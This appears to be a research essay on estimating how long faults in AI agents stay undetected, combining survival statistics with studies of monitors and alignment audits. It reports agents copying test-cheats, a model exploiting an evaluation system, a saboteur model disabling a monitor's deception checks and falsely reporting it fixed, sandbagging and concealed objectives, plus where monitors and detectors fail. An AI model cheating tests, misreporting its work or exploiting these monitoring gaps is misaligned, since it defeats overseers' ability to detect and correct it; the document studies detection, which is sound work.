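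In the first experiment, 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, which labeled programs "accepted" if they passed the tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures are for one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Other OpenAI models also copied cheats, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

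Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see the work of six neighbors. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents were always honest. The share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Eleven percent is about 21 agents per network, and the planted agent had only six neighbors. Vaid acknowledges that some agents cheated before any neighbor had, so the planted agent wasn't the only source. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record, which suggests that seeing teammates fail can lead agents to cheat. The effect also depended on the task, since no agent cheated in the networks that worked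 on a second problem. All the tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the study doesn't show how often such spread begins in ordinary use.

Spread makes the first detection come sooner, but more agents have the fault by then. Mastin and colleagues have a formula for this, which they developed for plant diseases. Suppose the share of faulty agents grows exponentially at a rate of g per day, and a company checks n agents a day with a probability s of recognizing the fault in an affected agent. If a check can recognize the fault only L days after an agent acquires it, the average share of faulty agents at first detection is

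share = g × e^(gL)/(s × n)

A company with 10,000 agents might check ten a day with s = 0.5. If a single agent has a fault that doesn't spread, the mean delay is 2,000 days. If the fault spreads at 10% a day and is recognizable immediately (L = 0), an average of 2% of the agents, or 200, have it at detection. The fault would take about 53 days to spread that far. Doubling the number of checks would halve the number of faulty agents at detection but shorten the delay by only about seven days. With ten checks a day and a fault that is unrecognizable for the first week, the average share at detection would be 4%.

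Misbehavior may keep spreading after it is detected, through whatever the agents share. In one of Vaid's experiments, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected programs stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better, keeping cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the spread.

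In a Google DeepMind experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. According to the newsletter Import AI (2026), one agent found a way to exploit the evaluation system, and the trick spread through a shared library of successful submissions and later through direct messages. Some agents objected. The agents had a private channel for reporting bugs and grievances, but nobody was actively monitoring it.

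## Estimating detection time when some cases are never found

A company that wants to know how long its agents' faults go undetected will usually start with its incident records, which contain only the faults that somebody found. The average detection time in these records tends to be too short, because faults that take longer to find are less likely to have been recorded yet, and some are never found at all.

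*When to Invest in Security?* (2017) uses a public database of breaches to calculate the probability of discovery over time. In the 150 entries with an exact discovery time, the mean was 198 days, and about 72% of the breaches were discovered sooner. The longest took six years, so the calculated probability of discovery reaches 100% at six years. This would happen no matter how many breaches were never discovered, because the database cannot include them.

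A censored case is known to analysts but was still undetected when the records ended. A truncated case is missing from the data because nobody has detected it. A test with planted faults produces censored cases, since the tester has a list of every fault. Incident reports have no such list, so their undetected cases are truncated. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024) warns against confusing the two and notes that ignoring truncation can make the mean delay look too short.

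Research on software vulnerabilities has to deal with both censored cases and cases missing from the data. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) examines how long publicly listed vulnerabilities stay unresolved, so a listed vulnerability that still has no fix is a censored case. A study of how long vulnerabilities stay undiscovered can't include those nobody has discovered yet.

### Planted faults that stay hidden

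Suppose a tester plants 20 faults, each in a different agent, and runs the test for 100 days. The security team finds eight of the faults within 30 days, after 15 days on average, but doesn't find the other 12 during the test. The median detection time for the eight found faults is under 30 days. The median for all 20 must be over 100 days, because more than half of the faults were still hidden when the test ended.

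The standard method for such data is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. It calculates S(t), the share of cases still undetected at time t, by multiplying one factor for each time tᵢ up to t at which somebody detected a fault:

S(t) = product of (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the number of faults detected at tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number at risk just before tᵢ, meaning still undetected and under observation. If the team finds the faults one at a time, the first factor is 19/20, the second is 18/19, and the eighth is 12/13. Their product is 12/20, so the curve falls to 60% by day 30 and stays there until day 100. The median is the time when the curve reaches 50%, so the correct result is "median not reached by day 100".

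Simple counting would have given the same 60%. The Kaplan–Meier estimator becomes useful when some cases leave the test early. Suppose the team finds four of the 20 faults by day 10, the company retires four other faulty agents on day 12 for unrelated reasons, and the team finds four more faults by day 30. Kaplan–Meier counts the retired agents' faults as at risk until day 12 and then drops them. The curve falls to 16/20 after the first four detections. The next four come from the 12 faults still at risk, so they multiply the curve by 8/12, which brings it to 53%. Counting the retired agents' faults as hidden until day 100 would give 60%, and leaving them out entirely would give 50%.

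This works only if the faults that dropped out early would otherwise have been detected at the same rate as the rest. If the company retired those four agents because they were behaving oddly, their faults would probably have been detected soon, and the 53% estimate would be too high.

The estimate is also imprecise because the test used only twenty faults. The 95% confidence interval around the original 60% runs from about 39% to 78%, so the test can't rule out that the team would find more than half of such faults within 100 days.

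The mean is harder to estimate than the median because it depends on how long the remaining 12 faults would take to find. Without further assumptions, the test shows only that the mean is at least 66 days, the value if the team had found all 12 on day 100. If the detection rate is constant, the estimated mean is 165 days, because the team made eight detections in 1,320 fault-days (8 × 15 + 12 × 100). But at that rate the team should have found about four more faults between day 30 and day 100, and the chance of finding none, as happened, is below 1%.

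The team's methods may be unable to find the remaining faults. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (2024) describes "cure models" for data in which some cases never reach the event. The name comes from medicine, where a cured patient never relapses. Such a model could separately estimate the share of faults that the team will never find and the detection times of the others. But a 100-day test would provide little evidence to distinguish a fault that takes ten years to find from one that is never found.

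RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017) used the Kaplan–Meier method to estimate how long software flaws stay secret. A private research group gave RAND data on 207 exploits, which are programs that take advantage of such flaws. The flaws behind 38% of them were still publicly unknown. RAND based its survival curve on 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear status. The median time until someone else discovered and disclosed the flaw was 5.07 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.71 to 7.55 years, and a quarter of the flaws were disclosed within 1.51 years. Because the curve never fell to zero, RAND had to assume a shape for the rest of it to calculate the mean, which was 6.9 years.

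RAND left 13 flaws out of the curve because they were in products that nobody maintained any more, and survival analysis normally assumes that every case ends eventually. The data also lacked an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations, and those were presumably still secret. Both omissions therefore probably made the median somewhat too short.

### Faults missing from the data

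Incident records are harder to correct. Suppose two faults begin every day for 100 days, and the company will find one of them after 10 days and the other after 400. By day 100, it has found 90 of the 200 faults. The other ten quick ones began too recently to have been found, and all 100 slow ones are still undetected. All 90 known cases took 10 days, so the company reports a mean of 10 days when the true mean is 205. It cannot tell from its data that the slow faults exist.

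If the slow faults took 60 days to find instead of 400, the company could correct the error. By day 100, it would have found 90 quick faults and 40 slow ones, with a mean detection time of about 25 days, compared with a true mean of 35. The 40 slow faults would all have begun in the first 40 days, because the company would not yet have found any that began later. Of the known faults that began in those 40 days, 40 would have taken 10 days to find and 40 would have taken 60. The company could conclude that half of its faults are slow and that the true mean is 35 days.

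Seaman, Presanis and Jackson (2021), in *Estimating a time-to-event distribution from right-truncated data in an epidemic*, describe a general version of this reasoning, which runs the Kaplan–Meier method backwards in time. For each delay j, it uses only the cases that began early enough for a delay of j days to be visible. Let Mⱼ be the number of those cases with a delay of at most j, and Dⱼ the number with a delay of exactly j. The share of delays no longer than t is then

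F(t) = product of (1 − Dⱼ/Mⱼ) over all j greater than t

In the example, D₆₀ is 40 and M₆₀ is 80, so half of the delays are shorter than 60 days.

The method cannot estimate delays longer than the period the data covers. With the 400-day faults, it would estimate every delay at 10 days. This is true of the faults the company finds within 100 days, but the data can't show what share of all faults those are. Seaman and colleagues warn that a small group with much longer delays may exist even when every observed delay is short. Their example is COVID-19 patients kept alive on ventilators for a long time.

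Alternatively, the analyst can assume a shape for the whole distribution of delays. The analyst then divides the probability of each observed delay by the probability that the delay would be short enough to appear in the data, and chooses the curve that fits best. *Estimating time-to-onset of adverse drug reactions from spontaneous reporting databases* uses this correction for reports of drug side effects, which, like incident reports, include a case only after the event.

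Seaman and colleagues show how much estimated delays can depend on the assumptions. In their sample of 304 people who had died with COVID-19 in England by April 5, 2020, the average time from first symptoms to death was 7.1 days. With one type of curve, the corrected mean was 19 or 36 days, depending on how they treated the growth of the epidemic. Across all their models, the estimated share of delays longer than 30 days ranged from 21% to 88%, compared with 2% in the sample. Two types of curve that looked similar over the first month differed widely after it.

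Growth in the number of new cases makes truncation worse, because more of the cases are recent and only their short delays are visible. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean m, and new faults have been increasing at a steady rate of r per day for a long time, then

mean delay among detected cases = m/(1 + r × m)

If the true mean dwell time is 100 days and new faults double every 100 days (r = 0.0069 per day), the detected cases average 59 days. A company rapidly adding agents could therefore report a short dwell time without being good at detection.

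Counts of recent cases also miss incidents that have happened but have not yet been reported. Sangari and Dallal estimated the number of these missing incidents in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*. The reported counts suggested a decline in recent months, but the corrected counts showed an increase.

Truncation can easily make detection appear to be getting faster, as an analysis of Linux kernel bugs shows. In *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, Qu (2026) collected 125,183 bugs whose fixes named the change that introduced them. Bugs introduced in 2010 took an average of 9.9 years to find, compared with 0.8 years for bugs introduced in 2022. Qu points out that a bug from 2022 cannot have a ten-year lifetime yet, and calls the data right-censored. Strictly speaking, the data is truncated, because it excludes bugs that nobody has found.

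Qu considers the share found within one year a fairer measure. It rose from 0% for bugs from 2010 to 69% for bugs from 2022. But the 69% is a share of the bugs found so far, and it will fall as more bugs from 2022 are found. A better comparison would give both groups the same amount of time, for instance by calculating the share found within one year among bugs found within three. The 0% is also hard to believe for a group of 1,033 bugs. Only about 28% of the kernel's fixes name the original change, and developers probably did so much less often in 2010 and 2011.

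### Estimating how many faults are missing

If a company has two independent ways of finding faults, it can estimate how many faults both missed. The method, called capture–recapture, comes largely from ecology. Researchers catch some animals, mark and release them, and later count how many animals in a second catch are marked.

Suppose a company's alerts reveal 30 faults and its audits reveal 20, with 12 on both lists. The company knows of 38 different faults (30 + 20 − 12). The alerts caught 12 of the 20 faults that the audits found, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all faults, their 30 cases imply a total of 50:

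total = (found by alerts × found by audits)/found by both = 30 × 20/12 = 50

About 12 faults therefore remain undetected. Because the counts are so small, the estimated total could be off by about 12 in either direction, so the number undetected could be anywhere from near zero to about 24.

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* sets out four conditions for the formula. The two sources must be independent, researchers must match cases between them correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given source, and the population must not change during the study. The population of faults in an AI agent can easily change, which violates the last condition. For example, if the agent's memory overwrites a planted entry before the audit, the audit cannot find it.

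Independence is often the weakest assumption because the people who find faults talk to one another. The table shows what happens if analysts tell the auditors about six faults that the auditors would otherwise have missed, or if the auditors skip six faulty agents because alerts have already identified them. The company knows of the same 38 faults in every row.

| Relationship between the channels | Alerts | Audits | Both | Estimated total | Estimated missing |
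|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 30 | 20 | 12 | 50 | 12 |
| Analysts tip off the auditors about six faults | 30 | 26 | 18 | 43 | 5 |
| Auditors skip six agents with known faults | 30 | 14 | 6 | 70 | 32 |

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) calls cases that one source refers to another "precaptured" and shows that they can seriously bias the standard estimates. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives a Norwegian example. When the police and the labor inspectorate learn of a death at work, the physician who examines the body probably hears about it too and records it as work-related. The overlap between the registers then partly reflects communication between the authorities.

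Two lists alone can't show whether the channels are independent. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends at least three sources for this reason. For AI agents, a third source could be customer reports. But extra sources don't help with faults that none of them can detect. If the company also had 50 faults that neither alerts nor audits could detect, the lists would still contain 30 and 20 cases with 12 in common, and the estimate would still be 50, although the true total would be 100. Latent misalignment that looks like ordinary work might well be among the faults that no source can detect.

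A correct total limits how far off the median can be, even though we can't tell from it how long the missing faults have existed. The median of the 38 known cases lies between the 19th and 20th shortest. If there are 50 faults in all, and the 12 missing ones last longer than most of the known ones, the true median lies between the 25th and 26th shortest known cases. It cannot be higher unless more faults are missing.

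### When better detection makes dwell time rise

A company can report a longer dwell time because its detection has improved. Suppose it normally finds ten faults a month, each after ten days, but 15 others have gone unnoticed for 400 days. It then buys a scanner that finds all 15 in the first month. The median dwell time for that month's 25 cases is 400 days, up from ten the month before, and it returns to ten the month after. Without the scanner, the reported median would have stayed at ten days, and the 15 faults would still be in the company's agents.

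Qu's Linux data shows a similar effect. The bugs fixed in 2025 had gone undiscovered for an average of 2.8 years, compared with 2.1 years for all bugs since 2005. In the networking code, the averages were 5.2 and 2.9 years. Qu attributes the difference to old bugs that developers found in 2025.

In *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?*, Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues (2022) looked for this pattern after the introduction of modern fuzzers, which automatically test programs with unusual inputs. They expected the average lifetime of fixed vulnerabilities to rise while fuzzers uncovered old flaws, then fall as fuzzers caught new ones quickly. They saw neither change in Linux, and the type of flaw that fuzzers mainly target followed the same trend as the others.

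Across 11 open-source projects, Alexopoulos and colleagues found a long-term rise of about 43 days per year in the average lifetime of the vulnerabilities fixed each year. This could mean that developers were introducing fewer new flaws and working through the old ones. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that flaws were accumulating as the code aged, because progress on old flaws should have changed the shape of the distribution, which stayed exponential. That argument isn't conclusive, because in the simple growth model above, a steady fall in new faults lengthens the average but leaves the distribution exponential. For example, if the true mean is 100 days and new faults halve every 200 days, the detected cases average 153 days.

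To see whether detection is improving, a company should group cases by when they began instead of when it found them, and compare the groups at the same length of time after the cases began. It then has to wait before it can judge its recent performance.

### Cases that began before the records

Missing records cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose a company keeps its logs for 90 days. Three of its cases lasted 20, 40 and 60 days, and two others were already under way on the first day of the logs. Recording those two as exactly 90 days gives a mean of 60, which is too low unless both began that day. Leaving them out gives a mean of 40, which is worse. It is best to record them as "at least 90 days" and treat them as censored. The median is then 60 days, however long those two cases lasted.

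The current version history of Linux begins in 2005, so the lifetime of any flaw already in the code by then would look too short. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore excluded such flaws from the data they used to check their method. This avoids false dates, but it also removes some of the oldest flaws.

The date of onset is often missing. Xu and Nguyen (2022), in *Statistical Modeling of Data Breach Risks*, studied 2,123 breach notices that organizations filed with California's attorney general between 2012 and 2020. The median time from breach to identification was 20 days and the mean was 101.8, but 36.65% of the notices lacked one of the two dates needed to calculate it. If organizations are less able to date old breaches than recent ones, the true median is longer than 20 days. Xu and Nguyen filled the gaps with a statistical model based on the complete notices, which helps only if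 the incomplete notices are similar to the complete ones.

### What a report should include

The table lists what readers need to interpret a dwell time, with entries for the test of 20 planted faults. Some details are invented.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Onset | The tester saves the false entry in the agent's memory |
| End point | An analyst recognizes the entry as malicious |
| Number at risk | 20 at the start, 12 from day 30 to day 100 |
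| Share detected by fixed times | 40% by day 30, 40% by day 100, median not reached |
| Exposure | 1,320 instance-days, with one copy of each agent |
| Discovery channel | Five by memory audit, two by alert, one by a user |
| Length of records | Logs of memory changes cover all 100 days |

For real incidents, the number at risk is unknown. The report can give the number of known cases, grouped by when they began, and an estimate of how many remain undetected, along with the assumptions behind that estimate. It should also include how much time there has been to detect the cases in each group.

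The share of cases detected by a fixed time is more useful than an average detection time because it remains meaningful when some cases are still undetected. UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis* describes a study that took a related approach to breaches affecting more than 500 Californians. Reporting took two quarters to reach 65% for breaches in early 2012 and three quarters for those in late 2021.

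The date of detection should be recorded separately from the date of any public notice. *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency* (2023) studied breach reports from eight US states, but only Maine had three years of discovery dates. The study therefore had to treat the time from breach to report as one interval, which combines the delay in detection with the delay in disclosure.

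Each date should also have a source. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, calculated how long attackers exploited software vulnerabilities before a fix was available. Of 3,756 exploitation dates, 1,041 fell on days when a catalog listed or imported a large batch of old entries. The exploitation had begun earlier, often by years. A company that copies its past AI incidents into a new register could similarly mistake the date of entry for the date of detection.

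Bonhomme and Dulaunoy record the source of every date, which helped them find an error in their first set of results. One data collector had counted the publication of attack code as exploitation, and these entries made up 40% of the exploitation dates. Their rules for missing information would also suit AI incidents. They label an interval that hasn't ended as open, and they list an interval with a missing date as unavailable instead of zero.

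## Detection time in controlled tests

Testers who plant a fault know when it began and can count the faults nobody found, which avoids two problems with incident records. In some tests, software monitors an agent and has to raise an alarm when the agent does something harmful. In others, people or AI agents search a model for a fault they know may be there.

### Alarms during a run

StepShield, the monitoring test by Felicia and colleagues, contains 9,429 runs of coding agents, of which 1,386 are harmful. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote the runs from 127 patterns of misconduct. The patterns came from agents the researchers had observed, security databases and reports of AI incidents. In a harmful run, the agent might copy secret keys to an outside address or give itself extra permissions. A label marks the first harmful step in each of these runs.

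The main comparison uses 216 runs, half of them harmful, based on patterns that played no part in developing the detectors. Each detector sees one step at a time, before the step takes effect, and only its first alarm counts. There are four detectors:

- A set of 847 pattern rules searches each step for suspicious text.
- A set of constraints in 23 categories forbids acts such as writing files outside the agent's own folder.
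- A language-model judge, GPT-4.1-mini, assesses each step in context.
- A hybrid applies the pattern rules first and passes uncertain steps to the judge.

Felicia and colleagues measure timing in two ways:

early intervention rate = harmful runs flagged between the first harmful step and three steps later / all harmful runs flagged

intervention gap = average of (step of the alarm − first harmful step)

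If the harm begins at step 6, only an alarm at steps 6 to 9 counts as early. The last column of the table shows the early rate multiplied by recall, the share of harmful runs flagged at all.

| Detector | Recall | Clean runs flagged | Early rate | Gap in steps | Early rate × recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 95.4% | 5.6% | 0.89 | −0.4 | 0.85 |
| Pattern rules | 86.1% | 77.8% | 0.23 | −5.0 | 0.20 |
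| Constraints | 24.1% | 25.0% | 0.08 | −5.3 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid | 75.9% | 44.4% | 0.40 | −2.7 | 0.30 |

The pattern rules have respectable recall, but their timing is no better than chance, since a detector that flagged every run at a random step would have an early rate of 0.24. More than three-quarters of the rules' alarms in harmful runs came before anything harmful had happened.

The rules' early alarms say little about whether a run is harmful, although stopping the agent before the harm would prevent it entirely. The rules flagged 86% of harmful runs and 78% of clean ones, so an alarm raises the odds that a run is harmful by a factor of only 1.1, compared with 17 for the judge. An analyst who investigated an early alarm would also find nothing wrong yet and would probably dismiss it.

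The early rate excludes missed runs, so a cautious detector can still have a high early rate. When Felicia and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini as the judge, the early rate rose to 0.97 but recall fell to 88%. The joint rate was still 0.85. The average intervention gap can also be misleading, because early and late alarms cancel out. For example, one alarm five steps early and another five steps late average to zero. The judge's average gap of −0.4 came from a small group of premature alarms, typically four steps early, while the median gap for the rest was zero.

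The judge did much worse on a larger set of 1,278 runs. Its recall was about 62%, its early rate was 0.59, and it flagged 36.4% of clean runs. The joint rate was therefore about 0.37 instead of 0.85. Felicia and colleagues attribute the difference to the clean runs in this set, which came from the same patterns they had used to develop the detectors and were artificially hard for the judge. Those clean runs might explain the false alarms, but they don't explain why the judge missed 38% of harmful runs instead of 5%, because recall depends only on harmful runs. A language-model judge in *SafetyDrift* (2026) caught 52.6% of violations and flagged 38.2% of safe runs, which suggests that the weaker result is not an anomaly.

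On the larger set, the judge's early rate also fell with run length, from 0.71 for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 0.47 for runs of 15 to 20. Longer runs usually have more harmless steps before the harm, and the judge can raise a premature alarm at any of them. The judge did slightly better when given only the five preceding steps than when given the whole history.

Three security engineers also reviewed 100 of the harmful runs step by step. Their joint early rate of 0.92 was close to the judge's 0.89 on the held-out runs. But every run in their sample was harmful, so the review doesn't show how often they would have raised a false alarm.

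### Why most alarms can be false

Harmful runs make up half of the 216 in the main comparison, but they should be much rarer in ordinary work. The share of alarms that are correct depends on recall r, the false-positive rate f and the share of runs that are harmful, b:

share of alarms that are correct = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

Felicia and colleagues calculate this for b = 8.1%, the proportion of harmful runs in their largest test set. Of 10,000 runs, 810 would be harmful, and the judge would flag 773 of them. It would also flag 515 of the 9,190 clean runs, so 60% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 9% for the pattern rules.

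If one run in 1,000 is harmful, 100,000 runs include 100 harmful ones. The judge flags 95 of these and about 5,600 clean runs, so only 1.7% of its alarms are correct. With the judge's recall and false-positive rate from the larger set, the figure would be about 0.2%.

This affects dwell time because a person has to read the alarms. A company with 1,000 runs a day, one of them harmful, would get about 57 alarms a day. At Prophet Security's estimate of 20 to 40 minutes per alert, reviewing them all would take 19 to 38 hours. One analyst who spends half an hour on each can review 16 in a working day, or 28% of them. If the rest are never read, the chance that someone recognizes a given harmful run falls from 95% to 27%, and the average wait until someone first recognizes one rises from about one day to nearly four.

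If one run in 1,000 is harmful, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. The 216-run test is too small to show a rate that low. The judge wrongly flagged 6 of 108 clean runs, or 5.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.6% to 11.6%. With o4-mini, there was one false alarm, or 0.9%, but the interval extends to about 5%. A tester would need around 3,000 clean runs without a false alarm to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 0.1%.

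### When an alarm counts as timely

Other tests define a timely alarm differently. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) counts an alarm as timely from the moment the agent first commits to something harmful until it carries out the attacker's overall goal. In one of the paper's roughly 6,200 transcripts, an agent drafts a fake email at message 14 to steal passwords, commits to sending it at message 25, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm is therefore timely from message 25 through message 68.

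In many of these transcripts, a malicious user splits a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. With false positives limited to 10%, most monitors flagged 78% to 96% of such runs, but the first flag fell inside the window in only 14% to 50%. Nearly all the other first flags came before the window. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 of these early flags and found that many were on preparatory steps. Only one came before the transcript contained anything harmful. A person who read one of these early flags might well recognize what the user was planning, so some of the flags counted as failures could be detections before the first harmful act.

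Timing was better for prompt injection, which is closer to a planted compromise. A monitor that read the whole conversation but judged only the agent's current action put its first flag inside the window in 95% of harmful runs, although the window was typically only two messages long. A similar monitor that judged the content of the whole conversation was barely better than chance at distinguishing harmful runs from clean ones. A monitor should probably judge what the agent is doing, since a malicious instruction in an email is harmless if the agent ignores it.

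In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) look for the last step at which stopping the agent would still prevent the harm. Across 4,033 runs from five collections, GPT-5.6 Sol intervened too late or not at all in 18.0% of unsafe runs and interrupted 17.5% of safe ones. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 22.2% and 11.5%. Both models are much newer than StepShield's judge, but StepShield used different runs, so the figures don't show whether monitors have improved.

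Under this definition, a monitor can easily achieve a low miss rate by stopping almost every run. ShieldAgent missed only 4.7% of unsafe runs but interrupted 65.3% of safe ones. Whether an alarm counts as a success can therefore depend on the test.

| Alarm in a harmful run | StepShield | Pramod and colleagues | Gu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five steps before the first harmful act | Not early, because premature | Outside the window | In time |
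| Two steps after it, with the damage still preventable | Early | Inside the window if the overall goal is unfinished | In time |
| Two steps after it, with the damage done | Early | Outside the window if the overall goal is complete | Too late |

Publishing the step of each alarm along with the labeled steps would be more useful for measuring dwell time. Readers could then calculate the delay from whichever onset they need.

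### Searching for a hidden fault

An alignment audit searches a model for unwanted tendencies, often before anyone has seen the model do harm. To test such audits, one group of researchers trains a fault into a model and another group tries to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), giving a model the goal of exploiting flaws in its own training rewards and training it to conceal that goal. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the goal.

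People can't repeat such an exercise once they know the answer, so researchers have since given the same task to AI agents. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. If attempts succeeded independently, the chance of at least one success would be 43% with four attempts and 75% with ten. Pooling many agents therefore seems to have raised the success rate less than independent attempts would have. This may be because the agents tended to fixate on early hypotheses, and the pooling step may also have discarded correct answers.

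Anthropic found that tools for examining the model's internal workings and searching its training data were key to success in this task. A company that uses someone else's model through an online service usually has neither. Anthropic also used this task while developing the agents, so their results may be better than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

AuditBench covers more kinds of fault. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviors, each in four differently trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, making 56 models in all. The behaviors include subtly favoring Russia's geopolitical interests and giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. The models don't normally admit to these behaviors when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can write up to 25,000 tokens before it has to submit ten guesses, and it succeeds if any is right.

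With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best additional tool, which had another model write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, without the usual chat format. The tool worked mainly on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it. Models that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing were the hardest, with an average success rate of 22.2% across tools.

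These results measure effort instead of elapsed time. After a fixed budget of 25,000 tokens of search with chat alone, 64.5% of faults were still hidden. This gives one point like those on a Kaplan–Meier survival curve. If every 25,000-token attempt had the same chance of success, finding a fault would take 2.8 attempts on average, or about 70,000 tokens.

But that average is not very informative, because the behaviors differ so much. With chat alone, the investigator found a hidden concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts across the four models that had it, which implies about 27,000 tokens per success. In one group of models, it found a bias against AI regulation in only 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, which implies about 400,000 tokens per success. With one of the better tools, it found the same bias in 15 of 16. The 400,000 figure is rough because it comes from a single success,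 but the better tool clearly helped more than a few extra attempts would have.

An investigation outside a test would also take more effort, because the investigator has no answer key. If only one of ten guesses were right, the company would be left with nine false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues found that false leads hurt performance even within the test. One tool made models admit to misalignment they didn't have, and the success rate with it fell to 22.3%.

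#### Hours of human search

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) recorded how long people spent searching for models that sandbag, meaning that they hide their abilities during a test. One team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tasks. The team gave the three honest models harmless quirks, such as double negatives, to make them look suspicious. Another team of the same size had to work out which models were sandbagging.

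After 160 person-hours, the searchers had classified only one of the five models correctly. They had missed one of the two sandbagging models and labeled all three honest ones as sandbagging. After another 80 person-hours, with permission to train the models, they had two correct. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average.

Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also improved some honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. Removing the fault was therefore easier than detecting it. A company that routinely retrained its models might remove a fault without learning that the fault had existed, and its records would contain no dwell time for it.

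Another audit took far less time. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two that had no such training. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test conversations with the models. One researcher used these conversations to classify all five models correctly within two hours.

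The researcher had an easier task than Taylor's searchers because the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment. One of them, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, disabled its checks for deception and reported that the monitor was fixed. The researcher also did this kind of work in Anthropic's real audits.

The automated auditor identified only one of the three sabotaging models without human help. Its notes on individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but the flags disappeared when it combined thousands of conversations into overall scores and a summary, partly because the two harmless models also misbehaved in minor ways. If the researcher had read only the summary, the time from flag to human recognition could have been indefinite.

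| Search | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues, without training the models | 160 person-hours | 1 of 5 models classified correctly |
| Taylor and colleagues, with training | 80 more person-hours | 2 of 5 |
| Treutlein and colleagues | Up to 2 hours for one person, plus the automated audit | 5 of 5 |
| Anthropic, hidden goal | One AI agent | 13% of attempts |
| Anthropic, hidden goal | Many AI agents, findings pooled | 42% |
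| AuditBench, chat alone | 25,000 tokens | 35.5% |
| AuditBench, best tool | 25,000 tokens | 58.0% |

Estimating dwell time from audit effort requires knowing how often a company audits each agent. Four people can spend 160 person-hours in one working week. If a company has 50 differently trained agents and its only audit team spends a week on each, the team returns to a given agent every 50 weeks. If each audit finds half of all faults, the inspection formula Δ(1/q − 1/2), with Δ = 50 weeks and q = 1/2, gives a mean delay of 75 weeks, although each search takes only a week. An automated search takes little enough effort to repeat every night, but repeating it helps only if later attempts can find faults that earlier ones missed.

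### Attack sources that keep switching

*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses "dwell time" to mean the number of consecutive jailbreak prompts from one source before the attacker switches to another. Jailbreak prompts are designed to make a model give harmful answers, and the paper's detector, Persist-3, tries to recognize when a stream of them begins to come from an unfamiliar attack method. Dwell time in this sense describes what the attacker does, whereas in the security sense it also depends on the defender.

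The Persist-3 detector averages its evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm if the average stays above a threshold for three prompts in a row. Each decision therefore depends on 12 prompts. When an attacker alternated between unfamiliar and familiar methods, the detector caught 45% of the unfamiliar stretches if each lasted 12 prompts, but only 8% if each lasted three, because familiar prompts kept diluting the evidence. Lengthening the stretches from 12 to 24 prompts raised the detection rate only to 46%.

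Even when the attacker switched every three prompts, Persist-3 raised an alarm during at least one unfamiliar stretch in 61% of the streams. A stream of 328 prompts contains about 55 unfamiliar stretches of this length. If the detector had an independent 8% chance of catching each, it would have caught at least one in about 99% of streams. The actual share was much lower, so some attack methods must be much harder for it to catch than others, and waiting longer does little to expose them.

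The average delay among detected cases is misleading here too. The detector rarely detected attack methods that closely resembled a familiar one, and any alarms tended to come early and by chance. Methods that it almost always missed could therefore appear to have the shortest delays, so Qian and colleagues report the detection rate and the delay separately.

### What planted faults can and can't show

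A planted fault is useful because its onset is known exactly, but the first harmful act can be debatable even in a test. Pramod and colleagues had AI models mark where harm first appeared in the transcripts with split requests. In a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them. An error of one or two messages matters little in a run of 70 messages, but it is important when the window is only two messages long.

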